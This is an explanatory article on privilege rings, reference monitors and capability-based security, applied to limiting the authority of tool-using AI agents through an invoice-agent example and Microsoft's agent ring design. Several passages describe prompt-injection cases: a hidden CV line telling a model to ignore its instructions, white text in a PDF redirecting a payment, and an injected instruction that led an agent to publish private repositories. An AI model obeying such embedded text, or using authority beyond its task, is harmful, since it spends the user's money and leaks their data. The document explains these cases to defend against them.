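# Privilege rings and capability-based security for AI agents

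## What an agent's authority is and why it needs limits

Privilege rings and capability-based security are two ways of limiting what a program can do. Operating-system designers developed both decades ago, when many people began to share one machine and one user could destroy another's work by mistake or on purpose. AI agents have brought the problem back. In an agent, a large language model chooses actions such as opening a file or paying a bill, and other software carries them out. An agent with no power over files or accounts is of little use, so whoever deploys one has to decide how much power to give it and how to enforce that limit.

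A small company might use an agent to handle its invoices. The agent reads the mailbox where bills arrive, looks up each supplier in a ledger, pays what the company owes and asks a second agent to format a monthly report. An accounts clerk set up the invoice agent and gives it its tasks.

### From text to action

The model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a documentation page for Claude developers, describes how that text leads to action. A developer first supplies a list of tools and the inputs each one takes. When the model's output contains a structured request for a tool, the surrounding program extracts the arguments, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model then continues, perhaps with another request, until it produces a final answer or stops for some other reason. A few tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers, but the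 model still only issues the request. For tools that the developer runs, the model receives the description and the result but never the code.

For the invoice agent, the loop might start with a request for unread messages. The program logs in to the mailbox and returns their text. In a later round, the model outputs a request to pay €1,200 to an account number, and a payment program that holds the company's bank credentials sends the money. No money moves until that program runs, so the natural place for a check is between the request and its execution.

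Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) build their review, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, around this gap. In accounting software without an agent, the clerk who presses "pay" has chosen the payment. With an agent, the person who set the task, the model that picked the action, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate, and the agent may plan and read through several rounds between the clerk's instruction and the request to the bank. Surapani and colleagues therefore want software to authorize each call as it happens, instead of relying on broad trust granted at the start.

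### Why a proposed call may not reflect the user's wishes

Some of what an agent reads comes from strangers. Prompt injection is text placed in such material to change what the agent does. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a line in a CV that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate. The model may comply, although the applicant never had access to the recruiter's system. A dishonest supplier could try the same on the invoice agent, with a line of white text in a PDF that gives a new account number and demands immediate payment.

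Database programmers solved a similar problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and a vulnerable program runs them. Parameterised queries keep commands and data apart, so the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and it receives the clerk's instructions and the supplier's PDF as one sequence. Developers can make attacks harder by marking the untrusted part or training the model to give it less weight. David C doubts that anyone will ever rule attacks out, and advises designers to plan for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

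The payment program cannot determine from a request whether the clerk wanted the payment or a hidden line prompted it, because both requests arrive in the same format, from the same model, under the same credentials. A model that misreads a bill also produces requests of this kind, even with no attacker involved. Surapani and colleagues point out that part of the problem is that a mailbox is both a resource the agent needs permission to read and a channel for hostile instructions. David C would rely mainly on fixed, non-AI safeguards that constrain the system's actions regardless of what text has reached the model.

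### Subjects, objects and the access matrix

Safeguards of that sort need a way of writing down who may do what, and computer scientists settled on one in the early 1970s. A subject is anything that can act, such as a user, a program or an agent. An object is anything that a subject can act on, such as a file or an account. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, arranged them in a table, the access matrix, with a row for each subject (Lampson's word was "domain") and a column for each object. Each cell lists the operations that the subject may perform on the object. The clerk's intentions for the invoice agent might look like this:

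| | Mailbox | Supplier ledger | Company bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accounts clerk** | read, send, delete | read, change | pay |
| **Invoice agent** | read | read | pay |
| **Outside supplier** | deliver a message | | |

An empty cell means no access, a principle that *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls fail-safe defaults. Under this principle, a system grants access only where a rule permits it, so a forgotten rule leads to a refusal, which someone will soon notice. In a system that grants access unless a rule forbids it, a forgotten rule leaves a security hole that may go unnoticed for years.

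The table shows rights at one moment. Miller, Yee and Shapiro object in *Capability Myths Demolished* that most people remember only this snapshot, though Lampson also gave rules for changing the cells. For instance, the owner of an object can add rights to it for other subjects. These rules matter as much as the cells. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that to find out whether a user called O'Hara can get at a certain file, one must check whether O'Hara has access now, can change the file's access settings, or can change who may change them. Removing "pay" from the invoice agent's row achieves little if the agent can edit the configuration file that stores the row.

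### Authority, and how much of it is too much

Even a complete matrix records only permissions, the operations that a subject may perform directly. Authority is everything a program or agent can cause to happen, directly or through others, and Miller and Shapiro argue in *Paradigm Regained* that security should be about authority. The computer scientist Alan Karp gave an example in *Permity*, a mailing-list discussion that Nicol began in 2026. Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that holds a site's home page, but anyone with a browser can see its contents because the server reads the file and sends them out. In the invoice table, the outside supplier has no permission on the bank account. But if a message from the supplier can steer the agent, the supplier has some authority to cause payments, which the supplier's row doesn't show.

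*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's effective authority as the set of all operation-resource pairs that the agent can cause the surrounding system to carry out at a given time, whether directly or through a credential or tool server within its reach. Call this set *H*, and let *N* be the pairs that the agent's present task needs. Least authority is the rule that each component gets only *N*, and excess authority is *H* minus *N*. Because *N* depends on the task, the same grant can be right for one task and excessive for the next. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) applies this standard in training by penalizing only privilege beyond what the given task requires.

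An agent can hold far more authority than its task needs. In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, a user connects a coding assistant to the code-hosting site GitHub and asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository. The task needs two read-only tools on that repository. A classic access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, on every repository the user can reach. If the user has 25 repositories and each tool works on all of them, the assistant has about 1,000 combinations of tool and repository, and the task needs only two. In an attack the paper cites, an instruction in a public repository steered an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing them. A token for reading one repository would have prevented this, but it would also have blocked the user's next job, fixing a failed build, which requires writing code. This is partly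 why people grant too much authority, and they did so before agents existed. In one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, identities used only 1% of their permissions.

Much of this authority is ambient, meaning that it applies automatically because of who makes the request, without the request mentioning it. Miller and colleagues compare it to a door that opens by itself for the right person, who never has to choose a key. When a Unix program opens a file, it supplies the file's name but no credential, and the system allows or refuses the request according to the user account the program runs under. Miller and Shapiro note that a game of Solitaire can therefore read its user's e-mail without breaking any rule of the operating system. Most agents work similarly, with one grant per session that covers every connected tool, according to *PRISM* (2026).

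The least authority a program needs depends partly on how it names its resources. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file. The command `cp` receives two file names as text. The user might type any names, so `cp` needs at least the authority to open every file the user can open. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the command shell opens the two files before passing them to `cat`. `cat` needs only those open files, although on ordinary systems it still runs with the rest of the user's authority. The invoice agent's payment tool resembles `cp` because it accepts any account number as text, so it must be able to pay anyone.

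Privilege escalation means gaining authority that the policy did not grant. The invoice agent escalates its privileges if it finds an administrator's password in an old message and uses it to alter the ledger. If a hidden line in a PDF leads it to pay a stranger with the payment tool it already had, it gains no new authority, because its authority was excessive from the start. The stranger has used the agent's authority to get money, which makes the agent what security researchers call a confused deputy. Fixing software bugs will not prevent this kind of payment, because every component worked as designed. Goel's *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* similarly traces many of the risks of cloud agents to over-privileged tools and leaks of ambient authority, rather than to a new type of vulnerability.

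### The reference monitor

A matrix on paper restrains nobody. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described the mechanism that has to stand behind it. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to reckon with a legitimate user who would write programs to break its protections. The study proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against the list of what that user may do. It set three requirements:

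1. The monitor must be tamper-proof. A program that can alter the check can switch it off.
2. The system must always invoke it. If some group of programs can skip the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and need the same scrutiny.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson checked a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system, against this list. The hardware confined a user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran without that limit, even when working on the user's behalf. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would not have fixed the design, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big to verify.

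A language model is an even worse candidate for the monitor. An instruction such as "never pay more than €5,000" is text among other text, and hostile text can outweigh it. No one can test a large neural network on every input it might receive, either. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that role prompts may steer an agent's behaviour but do not by themselves create an enforced boundary. The monitor has to be ordinary code between the model and the tools, and it has to cover every route. If the invoice agent can also run commands on a machine that stores the bank password, a check inside the payment tool fails the second requirement, because the agent could pay without using that tool. A monitor also enforces only the policy it has. If the policy lets the agent pay anyone, even a flawless monitor will approve the stranger's payment.

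### Three meanings of "capability"

The word "capability" often causes confusion in this field. In computer security, it means an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder define it as an "unforgeable ticket". A program that holds a capability for reading a ledger can read it without any further credential.

Many papers on agents use "capability" for an entry on the tool menu, the set of tools an agent can call. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026), for example, is about showing the model fewer risky tools. AI researchers also use the word for a model's abilities, such as writing working code or planning a long task. Having an ability doesn't give an agent the right to use it. In an example from *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, a research agent may know how to compose a valid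 order to a stockbroker, but its policy forbids it to place one. It is safest to keep "capability" for the unforgeable reference and to use "tool menu" and "ability" for the other two meanings.

### What the invoice agent needs

A clerk in a hurry will probably use their own logins to connect the agent's tools. The tools can then do whatever the clerk can do, which is much more than any step of the work requires.

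| Step | Tool | What the tool can do | What the step needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a bill | Mailbox | Read, send and delete any message | Read one message and its attachment |
| Check the supplier | Ledger | Read and change any record | Read one supplier's record |
| Pay | Payment | Pay any amount to any account | Make one payment, for the sum on the bill, to the account in the ledger |
| Format the report | Second agent | Use whatever access the invoice agent passes on | Read the list of payments and write one report |

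If the payment step must take the account number from the ledger, a hidden line in a PDF can't redirect the money unless the agent can also change the ledger. The supplier can still inflate the amount on the bill. The access needed also changes as the work proceeds. The agent no longer needs the mailbox once it has read the bill, and the second agent never needs the bank, so a single grant that covers the whole job gives more access than any one step needs.

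One way to limit an agent's authority is to rank the agents. The invoice agent is placed on a level that permits handling money, the formatting agent is placed on a lower level, and the higher level includes every right of the lower one. The other way is to give each agent specific permissions for its current task. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes that each permission name the resource, the operation, any limit on amounts, an expiry time, the approval required and whether the holder may pass it on.

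## How protection rings work

Protection rings come from Multics, a time-sharing system that MIT developed with Honeywell and, until 1969, Bell Telephone Laboratories. The first Multics machine had little hardware for rings, so software enforced them. *A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings* (Schroeder and Saltzer, 1972) describes the processor that took over almost all of the enforcement.

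Multics created a process for each user who logged in and ran the user's programs in that process. It divided memory into segments, each holding either a program or data. Each process had a table with one descriptor per segment. The descriptor recorded whether the process could read, write or execute the segment, and the processor checked it every time the process referred to the segment.

With only those three flags, every program in a process has the same rights, which is often too crude. In an example from Schroeder and Saltzer, user A wants user B to see a sensitive data segment only through a program that A provides, which audits each reference. B's process must be able to read the data while A's program is running, and at no other time. The process therefore needs several sets of rights, which Lampson calls domains, and a controlled way to move between them.

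### The nested-subset rule

The most general design would allow any number of domains, with any rights in each. Schroeder and Saltzer considered it a difficult research problem to build one that was also cheap, simple and convenient for programmers. The Multics designers instead fixed the number of domains and required them to nest. A process has *r* rings, numbered from 0 to *r* − 1. If R(*k*) is the set of rights in ring *k*, then

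R(*m*) ⊆ R(*n*) whenever *m* > *n*.

Ring 0 has the most rights and ring *r* − 1 the fewest. Multics had eight rings:

| Ring | Use in Multics |
|---|---|
| 0 | Core of the supervisor (the privileged part of the operating system): access control, input and output, sharing of memory and processors |
| 1 | Rest of the supervisor, such as accounting and file searches |
| 2–3 | Protected subsystems that users build |
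| 4 | Ordinary user programs |
| 5 | Programs under test, or borrowed from someone the user does not trust |
| 6–7 | Programs with no direct access to the supervisor, such as student work that a grading program runs |

Schroeder and Saltzer acknowledge that rings are a "restricted implementation of domains", and add that this description is "the result of hindsight". The designers began by generalizing the two modes, supervisor and user, that many computers already had.

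Nesting makes the hardware simple. If a process can write to a segment, it can do so from every ring between 0 and some number *w*, so the descriptor only has to store *w* and the processor only has to compare it with the current ring number. Nesting also makes the system easier to reason about: programmers could change the accounting code in ring 1 without recertifying ring 0, because nothing in ring 1 could damage ring 0.

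### Brackets and gates

The range of rings that may use a segment in a given way is a bracket. Three numbers in the descriptor, with R1 ≤ R2 ≤ R3, define all the brackets:

- **Write:** rings 0 to R1.
- **Read:** rings 0 to R2.
- **Execute:** rings R1 to R2.
- **Enter through a gate:** rings R2 + 1 to R3.

A flag can still switch off reading, writing or executing for the whole process. Three segments might have these settings:

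| Segment | R1, R2, R3 | Write | Read | Execute | Enter through a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting procedure | 1, 1, 5 | off | 0–1 | 1 | 2–5 |
| Accounting records | 1, 1, 1 | 0–1 | 0–1 | off | none |
| User's working file | 4, 5, 5 | 0–4 | 0–5 | off | none |

The execute bracket starts at R1 rather than 0 so that a privileged program can't accidentally run outer-ring code with the program's greater rights. Using R1 for two purposes also prevents the dangerous mistake of making a segment both writable and executable in more than one ring.

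A gate is a place in a program where callers from outer rings may enter. Gates ensure that the code at the entry point always runs first and controls the use of the inner ring's rights. Without them, a program in ring 4 could jump into the middle of a ring 1 procedure, just past the instructions that check the request, and the rest of the procedure would run with ring 1's rights. Multics puts a segment's gates at its beginning, so the descriptor only needs to record how many there are. Moving to a higher-numbered ring needs no gate because the process only loses rights.

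### A call from ring 4 to ring 1 and back

Suppose a user's program in ring 4 calls the accounting procedure in ring 1 to write the user's current charges into a buffer in the working file.

1. The program makes a list of arguments, in this case the address of the buffer, and loads the location of the list into a pointer register. Besides an address, each pointer register holds a ring number, which the hardware never lets fall below the current ring. Here it is 4.
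2. The program executes a CALL instruction aimed at one of the procedure's gates. The processor finds that ring 4 lies between 2 and 5 and that the target is a gate, so it accepts the call. It would refuse a call from ring 6, or a call to any other location in the procedure.
3. The processor changes the current ring to 1, the top of the procedure's execute bracket. It also works out from the new ring number where ring 1 keeps its stack, the memory for its temporary data. The caller has no influence on that location.
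4. The procedure reads the accounting records, which ring 4 cannot do, and writes the charges into the buffer.
5. The procedure executes a RETURN instruction through a pointer register that still carries the caller's ring number. The processor changes the current ring back to 4 and raises the ring number in every pointer register to at least 4, so the program continues with only the rights it had before.

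Crossing between rings doesn't require the supervisor to intervene. On the older machine, each crossing in either direction interrupted the program and started a supervisor procedure.

### Checking the caller's arguments

In step 4, the procedure writes to an address that the caller chose. A malicious program could supply the address of the accounting records instead of the address of its own buffer. The program has no right to change those records, but the procedure does, and would overwrite them. The procedure would then be a confused deputy, like the compiler that the programmer Norm Hardy later made famous.

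The processor prevents this by checking each reference against the highest-numbered ring that could have influenced the address. For an address that comes from an argument list, this effective ring is

*e* = max(*c*, *p*, *i*, *w*),

where *c* is the current ring, *p* is the ring number in the pointer register, *i* is the ring number stored with the address in the list, and *w* is the top of the write bracket of the segment that contains the list. The last term is there because any program in rings 0 to *w* could have altered the list. If the address leads through further stored addresses, the processor includes *i* and *w* for each of them.

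In the example, *c* is 1 and the other three are 4, so *e* is 4. Ring 4 can write to the working file, so the honest request succeeds. Only rings 0 and 1 can write to the accounting records, so the processor stops the malicious request, even though the procedure is running in ring 1. The protection also works across a chain of calls. If a program in ring 5 passes an address to a subsystem in ring 3, which passes it to ring 1, the processor still treats the request as coming from ring 5. Schroeder and Saltzer note that the privileged procedure can defeat the check by resetting the stored ring number to zero.

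This works because the processor can trace where an address came from. Nobody can trace a language model's output this way because the model mixes the clerk's instructions with the supplier's PDF. If the rule were applied strictly, every request would get the ring number of the least trusted text the model had read, so the invoice agent would lose permission to make payments as soon as it opened an invoice.

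The x86 processors found in most PCs and servers have a similar check. *Segment-Level Protection*, a section of the manual for Intel's 80386 processor, describes four privilege levels, from 0 to 3. Each segment has a single level in place of the Multics brackets. A program can use a data segment only if

segment's level ≥ max(current level, requestor's level).

The requestor's level is a number stored in the selector, the value a program uses to name a segment. The manual gives the example of a procedure called FREAD, which copies data from a file into a buffer. A user's program could pass FREAD a pointer into the operating system's file tables, and FREAD would corrupt them. To prevent this, FREAD must first use the ARPL instruction to make sure the number in the selector is at least the caller's level. Multics does this automatically for ordinary arguments, but on x86 a programmer can forget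 to do it.

### Calls to a less privileged ring

A program in ring 1 may also need to call a procedure that runs only in ring 4. Schroeder and Saltzer call this an upward call because the ring number rises, and their hardware doesn't carry it out alone.

One problem with a call from ring 1 to ring 4 is that the caller may pass arguments that the called procedure has no right to read. A call from ring 4 to ring 1 doesn't have this problem, because ring 1 has every right that ring 4 has. Schroeder and Saltzer consider three remedies. The caller could pass only arguments that ring 4 can already access, but programmers would then have to treat upward calls differently from all others. The system could temporarily give ring 4 access to the segments containing the arguments, but this would expose everything else in those segments. Or it could copy the arguments into a segment that ring 4 can access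 and copy them back afterward, but then other programs running at the same time could not share them.

The return is also awkward, because it takes the process from ring 4 back to the greater rights of ring 1 and so needs a gate. The system must create this gate when the call is made and destroy it after the return. If calls nest, only the most recent gate must work. Schroeder and Saltzer saw no obvious way to do this in hardware, so an upward call interrupts the program and a supervisor procedure makes the arrangements. The 80386 is stricter and forbids calls to level 3 from any other level.

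The invoice agent makes this kind of call when it asks the formatting agent for a report. The more privileged agent needs help from the less privileged one and has to decide which data to share. People who use several agents will often want a trusted agent to delegate work to less trusted ones, and rings are least convenient for this.

### Programs that distrust each other

A ring protects its contents only from higher-numbered rings. Suppose one user's process needs two subsystems from different suppliers, a proprietary compiler and a program that controls access to a confidential database. If the compiler runs in ring 2 and the database program in ring 3, the compiler can read the confidential data. Swapping their rings lets the database program read the compiler's code. If they share a ring, each can access the other. Schroeder and Saltzer acknowledge that rings do not provide for "mutually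 suspicious programs" in a single process, and that each ring of a process can protect only one subsystem at a time.

When two tasks need different sets of rights and neither set contains the other, any assignment of rings gives at least one task more authority than it needs. Suppose the tasks need sets A and B and run in rings *i* and *j*, so that A ⊆ R(*i*) and B ⊆ R(*j*). If *i* ≤ *j*, then R(*j*) ⊆ R(*i*), so R(*i*) contains both A and B. If *i* > *j*, then R(*j*) contains both by the same reasoning. One task therefore runs with at least A ∪ B, which includes every right that only the other task needs. There is always at least one such right, because neither set contains the other. Adding more rings doesn't remove this excess, because the proof holds for any number of them.

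The excess grows quickly with the number of tasks. If *n* tasks each need *s* rights and no two tasks share any, the innermost task holds all *ns* rights. Even with a separate ring for each task, the total excess is at least *sn*(*n* − 1)/2. For example, ten tasks that need two rights each would together hold at least 90 more rights than they need.

The invoice job has four steps. Reading a bill requires two rights (to the message and the attachment), and so does formatting the report (to the payment list and the report). Checking the supplier and paying require one right each. No two steps share a right, so the job needs six in total. The table compares four ways to grant these rights and counts a right once for each step that holds it.

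| Arrangement | Rights held, over all steps | Excess | Steps that can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grant for the whole job | 24 | 18 | 4 |
| Four rings, arranged for the smallest excess | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| Four rings, with payment innermost | 15 | 9 | 1 |
| A separate set of rights for each step | 6 | 0 | 1 |

The second row puts the supplier check in the outermost ring and payment in the next ring inward. The steps that read bills and format the report are further in, so both can also pay. In the third row, the steps from the outermost ring inward are check, read, format and pay.

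Rings improve on a single grant by removing at least half of the excess. But the count gives the right to read a record the same weight as the right to send money, and the arrangement with the smallest excess lets the step that opens strangers' PDFs make payments. Putting payment in the innermost ring prevents this, but the payment step can then read the mailbox, which may contain a hidden instruction. If nesting is the only limit, at least one step can both read mail and make payments.

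### Access lists alongside the rings

Multics limited access by user as well as by ring. Each segment had an access control list of the users who could use it, and the flags and ring numbers in a process's descriptors came from its user's entries in those lists. The nesting rule therefore applied only within a process, and two users' processes could have entirely different rights in the same ring. For example, only system administrators' processes could use the gate for registering new users.

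If the company registered its mail reader and its payment agent as separate users, both could run in ring 4 without sharing any rights. The access lists would separate the agents from each other, and the rings would protect the supervisor from both. But the company would have to maintain an account for each kind of task, and because the agents would now run in separate processes, they could no longer call each other like ordinary procedures.

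Multics also limited changes to the lists. A program in ring *n* could not put a ring number below *n* in any entry, so a user's program in ring 4 could not create a procedure that ran in ring 1. This limit addresses Saltzer and Schroeder's question about who can change the rules as well as who has access now.

### From eight rings to two

Even Multics made little use of its rings at first. When software still handled ring crossings, the designers used two rings for the supervisor and one for users, and for a time they merged the two supervisor rings. Slow crossings also encouraged programmers to put too much code in ring 0. The package that controlled typewriter terminals needed protection for only two operations, copying data in and out of shared buffers and starting the transfer, yet all of it ran in ring 0. Schroeder and Saltzer hoped that faster crossings would lead programmers to put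 less code there.

Later systems mostly went back to two levels. Windows used only rings 0 and 3 of the four on Intel's processors because it also had to run on other makers' machines, according to Roman's *Windows Architecture*. The x86 design also made the middle rings less useful. Segments distinguish all four levels, but modern operating systems protect memory mainly through pages, which are small blocks of fixed size. Page protection separates only user from supervisor, according to Intel's *System Virtual Machines* (2005). Rings 0, 1 and 2 all count as supervisor, so a device driver in ring 1 could overwrite the pages of a kernel (the core of an operating system) in ring 0.

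With only two privilege levels, any code that needs more than user privileges tends to get full privileges. Roman points out that Windows device drivers run in ring 0, where they have access to all system code and memory, so a faulty driver can bring down the whole machine. In Windows NT 4.0, Microsoft also moved part of the code that draws windows and handles the keyboard and mouse into ring 0.

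The newest processors can shut off the middle rings. Intel's *Flexible Return and Event Delivery (FRED) Specification* (2025) defines a faster and more robust way to switch between privilege levels. It always enters ring 0 and returns to user programs only in ring 3, so no program can enter ring 1 or 2 while FRED is on. FRED also removes call gates, the x86 version of the Multics gates, according to the Xen Project's *FRED* documentation. After FRED reached the market in Intel's Panther Lake processors, Anvin (2026), in *x86/fred*, changed Linux development code to enable it by default on any processor that supports it. A Xen Project (2026) patch from June sets the same default for AMD processors.

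### Levels beneath ring 0

As the middle rings fell out of use, engineers added new levels at the privileged end. A hypervisor is software that runs several operating systems on one machine. Each guest system is designed to run in ring 0, but there it could take over the hypervisor and the other guests. Early x86 hypervisors therefore kept ring 0 for themselves and ran the guest's kernel in a less privileged ring, often ring 1. Ring 1 did not work for 64-bit guests, which relied on page protection, so their kernels had to run in ring 3 alongside ordinary programs.

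Intel's solution was to duplicate the rings. *UML and the Intel VT extensions* (Dike, 2005) describes a new set of guest rings, 0 to 3, next to the original ones, which became the host rings. A guest kernel can run in guest ring 0 and use the usual instructions for moving between rings. But when it tries to use a device, the processor stops it and hands control to the hypervisor, according to Oracle's *Details About Hardware Virtualization*. Engineers often call the hypervisor's level "ring −1", although no processor register holds that number.

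The manufacturer's firmware has its own level. In a 2014 guest lecture at Dartmouth College, Torrey described System Management Mode as "ring −2", a mode that runs code from the chipset's maker where neither the operating system nor the hypervisor can see the code or access its memory. Some engineers use "ring −3" for the separate management processors built into many machines.

Because of these additions, code running in ring 0 may not fully control the machine. A reference monitor in a guest's kernel can check every program in that guest's ring 3, but the hypervisor can alter the monitor without the guest's permission. Anderson requires the monitor to be tamperproof, so its owner must also trust every level beneath it, including firmware that the owner cannot inspect from the operating system.

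## Privilege tiers built for AI agents

A processor's privilege rings don't distinguish one AI agent from another. The programs that carry out agents' requests usually all run in ring 3, and the processor handles a bank payment like any other network traffic. To rank agents, software has to assign each one a level, called a privilege tier, and check it.

Microsoft (2026) released a four-tier design in April as part of its Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source package that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. Microsoft calls the tiers execution rings and numbers them from 0 to 3, like the rings on Intel's processors. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, compares most agent software to a computer on which every program runs as root, the administrator account with full control of the system.

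### Why Microsoft chose rings

Microsoft's *ADR 0002* (2026), a decision record dated 26 March, explains why the designers preferred rings to the main alternative, role-based access control, in which an administrator gives each role, such as "accounts clerk", a list of permissions. A role stays the same while the risk changes, and it doesn't reflect whether anyone can undo an action or whether the agent has recently misbehaved. The designers wanted a small, predictable set of levels that correspond to how much damage an agent could do, without having to invent a new role for every agent.

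According to the record, rings are coarser than roles, so Microsoft keeps roles for human administrators and adds other policies, permission scopes and approval steps on top of the rings to handle detailed authorization. The rings are the primary control on a running agent, but the designers never expected them to determine whether a particular payment is right.

Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor*, the download page for the ring software, contrasts "static and binary" access control with rings that an agent earns and can lose. An agent's level does change with its record, but access is still binary because each check ends in a yes or a no.

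### From trust score to ring

Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026), a draft specification dated 17 May, sets out the algorithm. Microsoft's documentation site still listed the draft in June, but the site's *Changelog* page was empty, so it is unclear whether the draft had been revised. The "hypervisor" is an ordinary program, unrelated to the software that runs several operating systems from beneath ring 0.

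Each agent has an effective score between 0 and 1, which determines its ring:

| Ring | What an agent needs | Actions at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Root | No score is enough; a human engineer must approve | Change the hypervisor's settings, penalize agents |
| 1, Privileged | Score above 0.95, plus consensus | Irreversible changes |
| 2, Standard | Score above 0.60 | Reversible changes |
| 3, Sandbox | Nothing; this is the default | Reading |

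An agent with a score of 0.97 but no consensus goes into Ring 2. The specification treats consensus as a yes-or-no input and doesn't define whose agreement counts.

The score mostly reflects past conduct. Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* computes it on a scale from 0 to 1,000:

score = 0.35 × compliance + 0.25 × task success + 0.25 × behaviour + 0.15 × identity

Each component is also scored from 0 to 1,000. The compliance score depends on the share of actions that passed policy checks, with 50 points deducted for each violation. The task success score drops by 100 points for each failed task, and the behaviour score drops by 200 for each anomaly, such as a sudden burst of activity. The identity score depends on factors such as whether the agent has valid credentials and a sponsor.

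These weights make the score a measure of usefulness as well as good behaviour, and, oddly, an agent can lose more points by failing at a task than by breaking a rule. If an agent has full marks on everything, a policy violation lowers its score by about 17.5 points and a failed task lowers it by 25. The agent would still qualify for Ring 1 after two violations, with about 965 points, but not after two failed tasks, which would leave it with exactly 950.

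A newly registered agent with a verified sponsor starts at 600 points and can gain at most 50 a day. If the effective score is this number divided by 1,000, the agent starts at exactly 0.60, just short of Ring 2, and needs at least eight days to reach the score for Ring 1.

### From action to ring

The toolkit also works out which ring each action requires. Whoever registers an action describes it in a short record, which includes whether the action is administrative, whether it only reads data, and whether its effects are fully, partly or not at all reversible. The software then applies these rules in order:

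1. An administrative action requires Ring 0.
2. An action that changes something irreversibly requires Ring 1.
3. A read-only action requires Ring 3.
4. Anything else requires Ring 2.

Let *a* be the agent's ring and *q* the ring that the action requires. The check allows the action only if

*q* ≠ 0 and *a* ≤ *q*.

The table applies this to the invoice agent in two cases. A score of 0.80 puts the agent in Ring 2, and a score of 0.97 with consensus puts it in Ring 1.

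| Action | Type | Required ring | Agent in Ring 2 | Agent in Ring 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a supplier's bill | Read-only | 3 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Look up the supplier in the ledger | Read-only | 3 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Save the monthly report | Reversible | 2 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Change a supplier's account number in the ledger | Reversible | 2 | Allowed | Allowed |
| E-mail a supplier | Irreversible | 1 | Refused | Allowed |
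| Pay a bill | Irreversible | 1 | Refused | Allowed |
| Change the ring settings | Administrative | 0 | Refused | Refused |

In Ring 2 the agent can't pay anyone, even if a hidden line in a PDF tells it to. But it also can't do its job, so the company has to get it into Ring 1, where it passes the ring check for every other irreversible action too. Microsoft's *Tutorial 06 — Execution Sandboxing* gives releasing software to a company's servers as an example of a Ring 1 action. An agent that has earned Ring 1 access to pay bills can therefore also release software, unless some other control stops it.

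The ledger entry is a worse problem. Changing an account number counts as reversible because anyone can change it back, so a Ring 2 agent may do it. But if a hidden line of text causes that agent to change the number, an uncompromised Ring 1 agent can make irreversible payments to the wrong account before anyone corrects it. The classification doesn't account for this because it applies to each action separately.

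The required ring also depends heavily on how the developer describes the action. The specification accepts "partly reversible" as a description and allows up to one day for undoing an action. Some payment services let a customer cancel a transfer within a few hours, so a developer could fairly describe such a payment as partly reversible. That would lower the required privilege from ring 1 to ring 2.

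### Resource limits and temporary elevation

Each ring comes with limits on what an agent can use. The specification's defaults are:

| Ring | Network | Files | Start other programs | Tools at once | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any destination | All | Yes | 32 | 100 |
| 1 | Any destination | All | Yes | 16 | 50 |
| 2 | Approved destinations | The agent's own and any granted | Yes | 8 | 20 |
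| 3 | None | None | No | 2 | 5 |

Promotion thus brings much more than the right to perform irreversible actions. When the invoice agent moves from Ring 2 to Ring 1 so that it can reach the bank, it also gains access to every file and is no longer limited to a list of approved network destinations. Both changes would help an attacker steal documents. Ring 3, in the bottom row, grants too little access. Reading a file requires only Ring 3, but agents in Ring 3 have no access to files, so the ring check can allow a request that the resource check denies.

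Microsoft's documents give different request limits. The tutorial allows an agent in Ring 3 ten calls a minute, while the specification's default works out to 300.

An agent that occasionally needs a higher ring can ask for temporary elevation, as a Unix user runs a single command as administrator with `sudo`. The request specifies the ring, the duration and the reason. For Ring 1, the agent needs a score of at least 0.85 and a sponsor's attestation. Elevation lasts five minutes by default and an hour at most, and it can never reach Ring 0.

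Temporary elevation suits the invoice agent better than permanent membership of Ring 1. The agent could work in Ring 2 and move up only when it had bills to pay. But elevation grants all of Ring 1's rights, not just permission to make one payment. At 50 requests a second, the agent could make about 15,000 requests with those rights in five minutes. The free public preview of *Agent Hypervisor* includes the commands for elevation but refuses every elevation request, and Microsoft reserves the working feature for its Enterprise Edition.

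### What the ring check misses

The check compares two numbers, neither of which depends on whose account the agent is paying, how much it is paying or why. If a hidden line leads a Ring 1 agent to send €1,200 to a stranger, *a* and *q* are both 1, as they are for a legitimate payment. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists a similar risk among those that remain, namely tools that "behave unsafely inside their allowed scope". It recommends explicit human approval for financial actions, which would help if the clerk compared the account number with the ledger each time. It also lists people approving unsafe actions under time pressure as a remaining risk.

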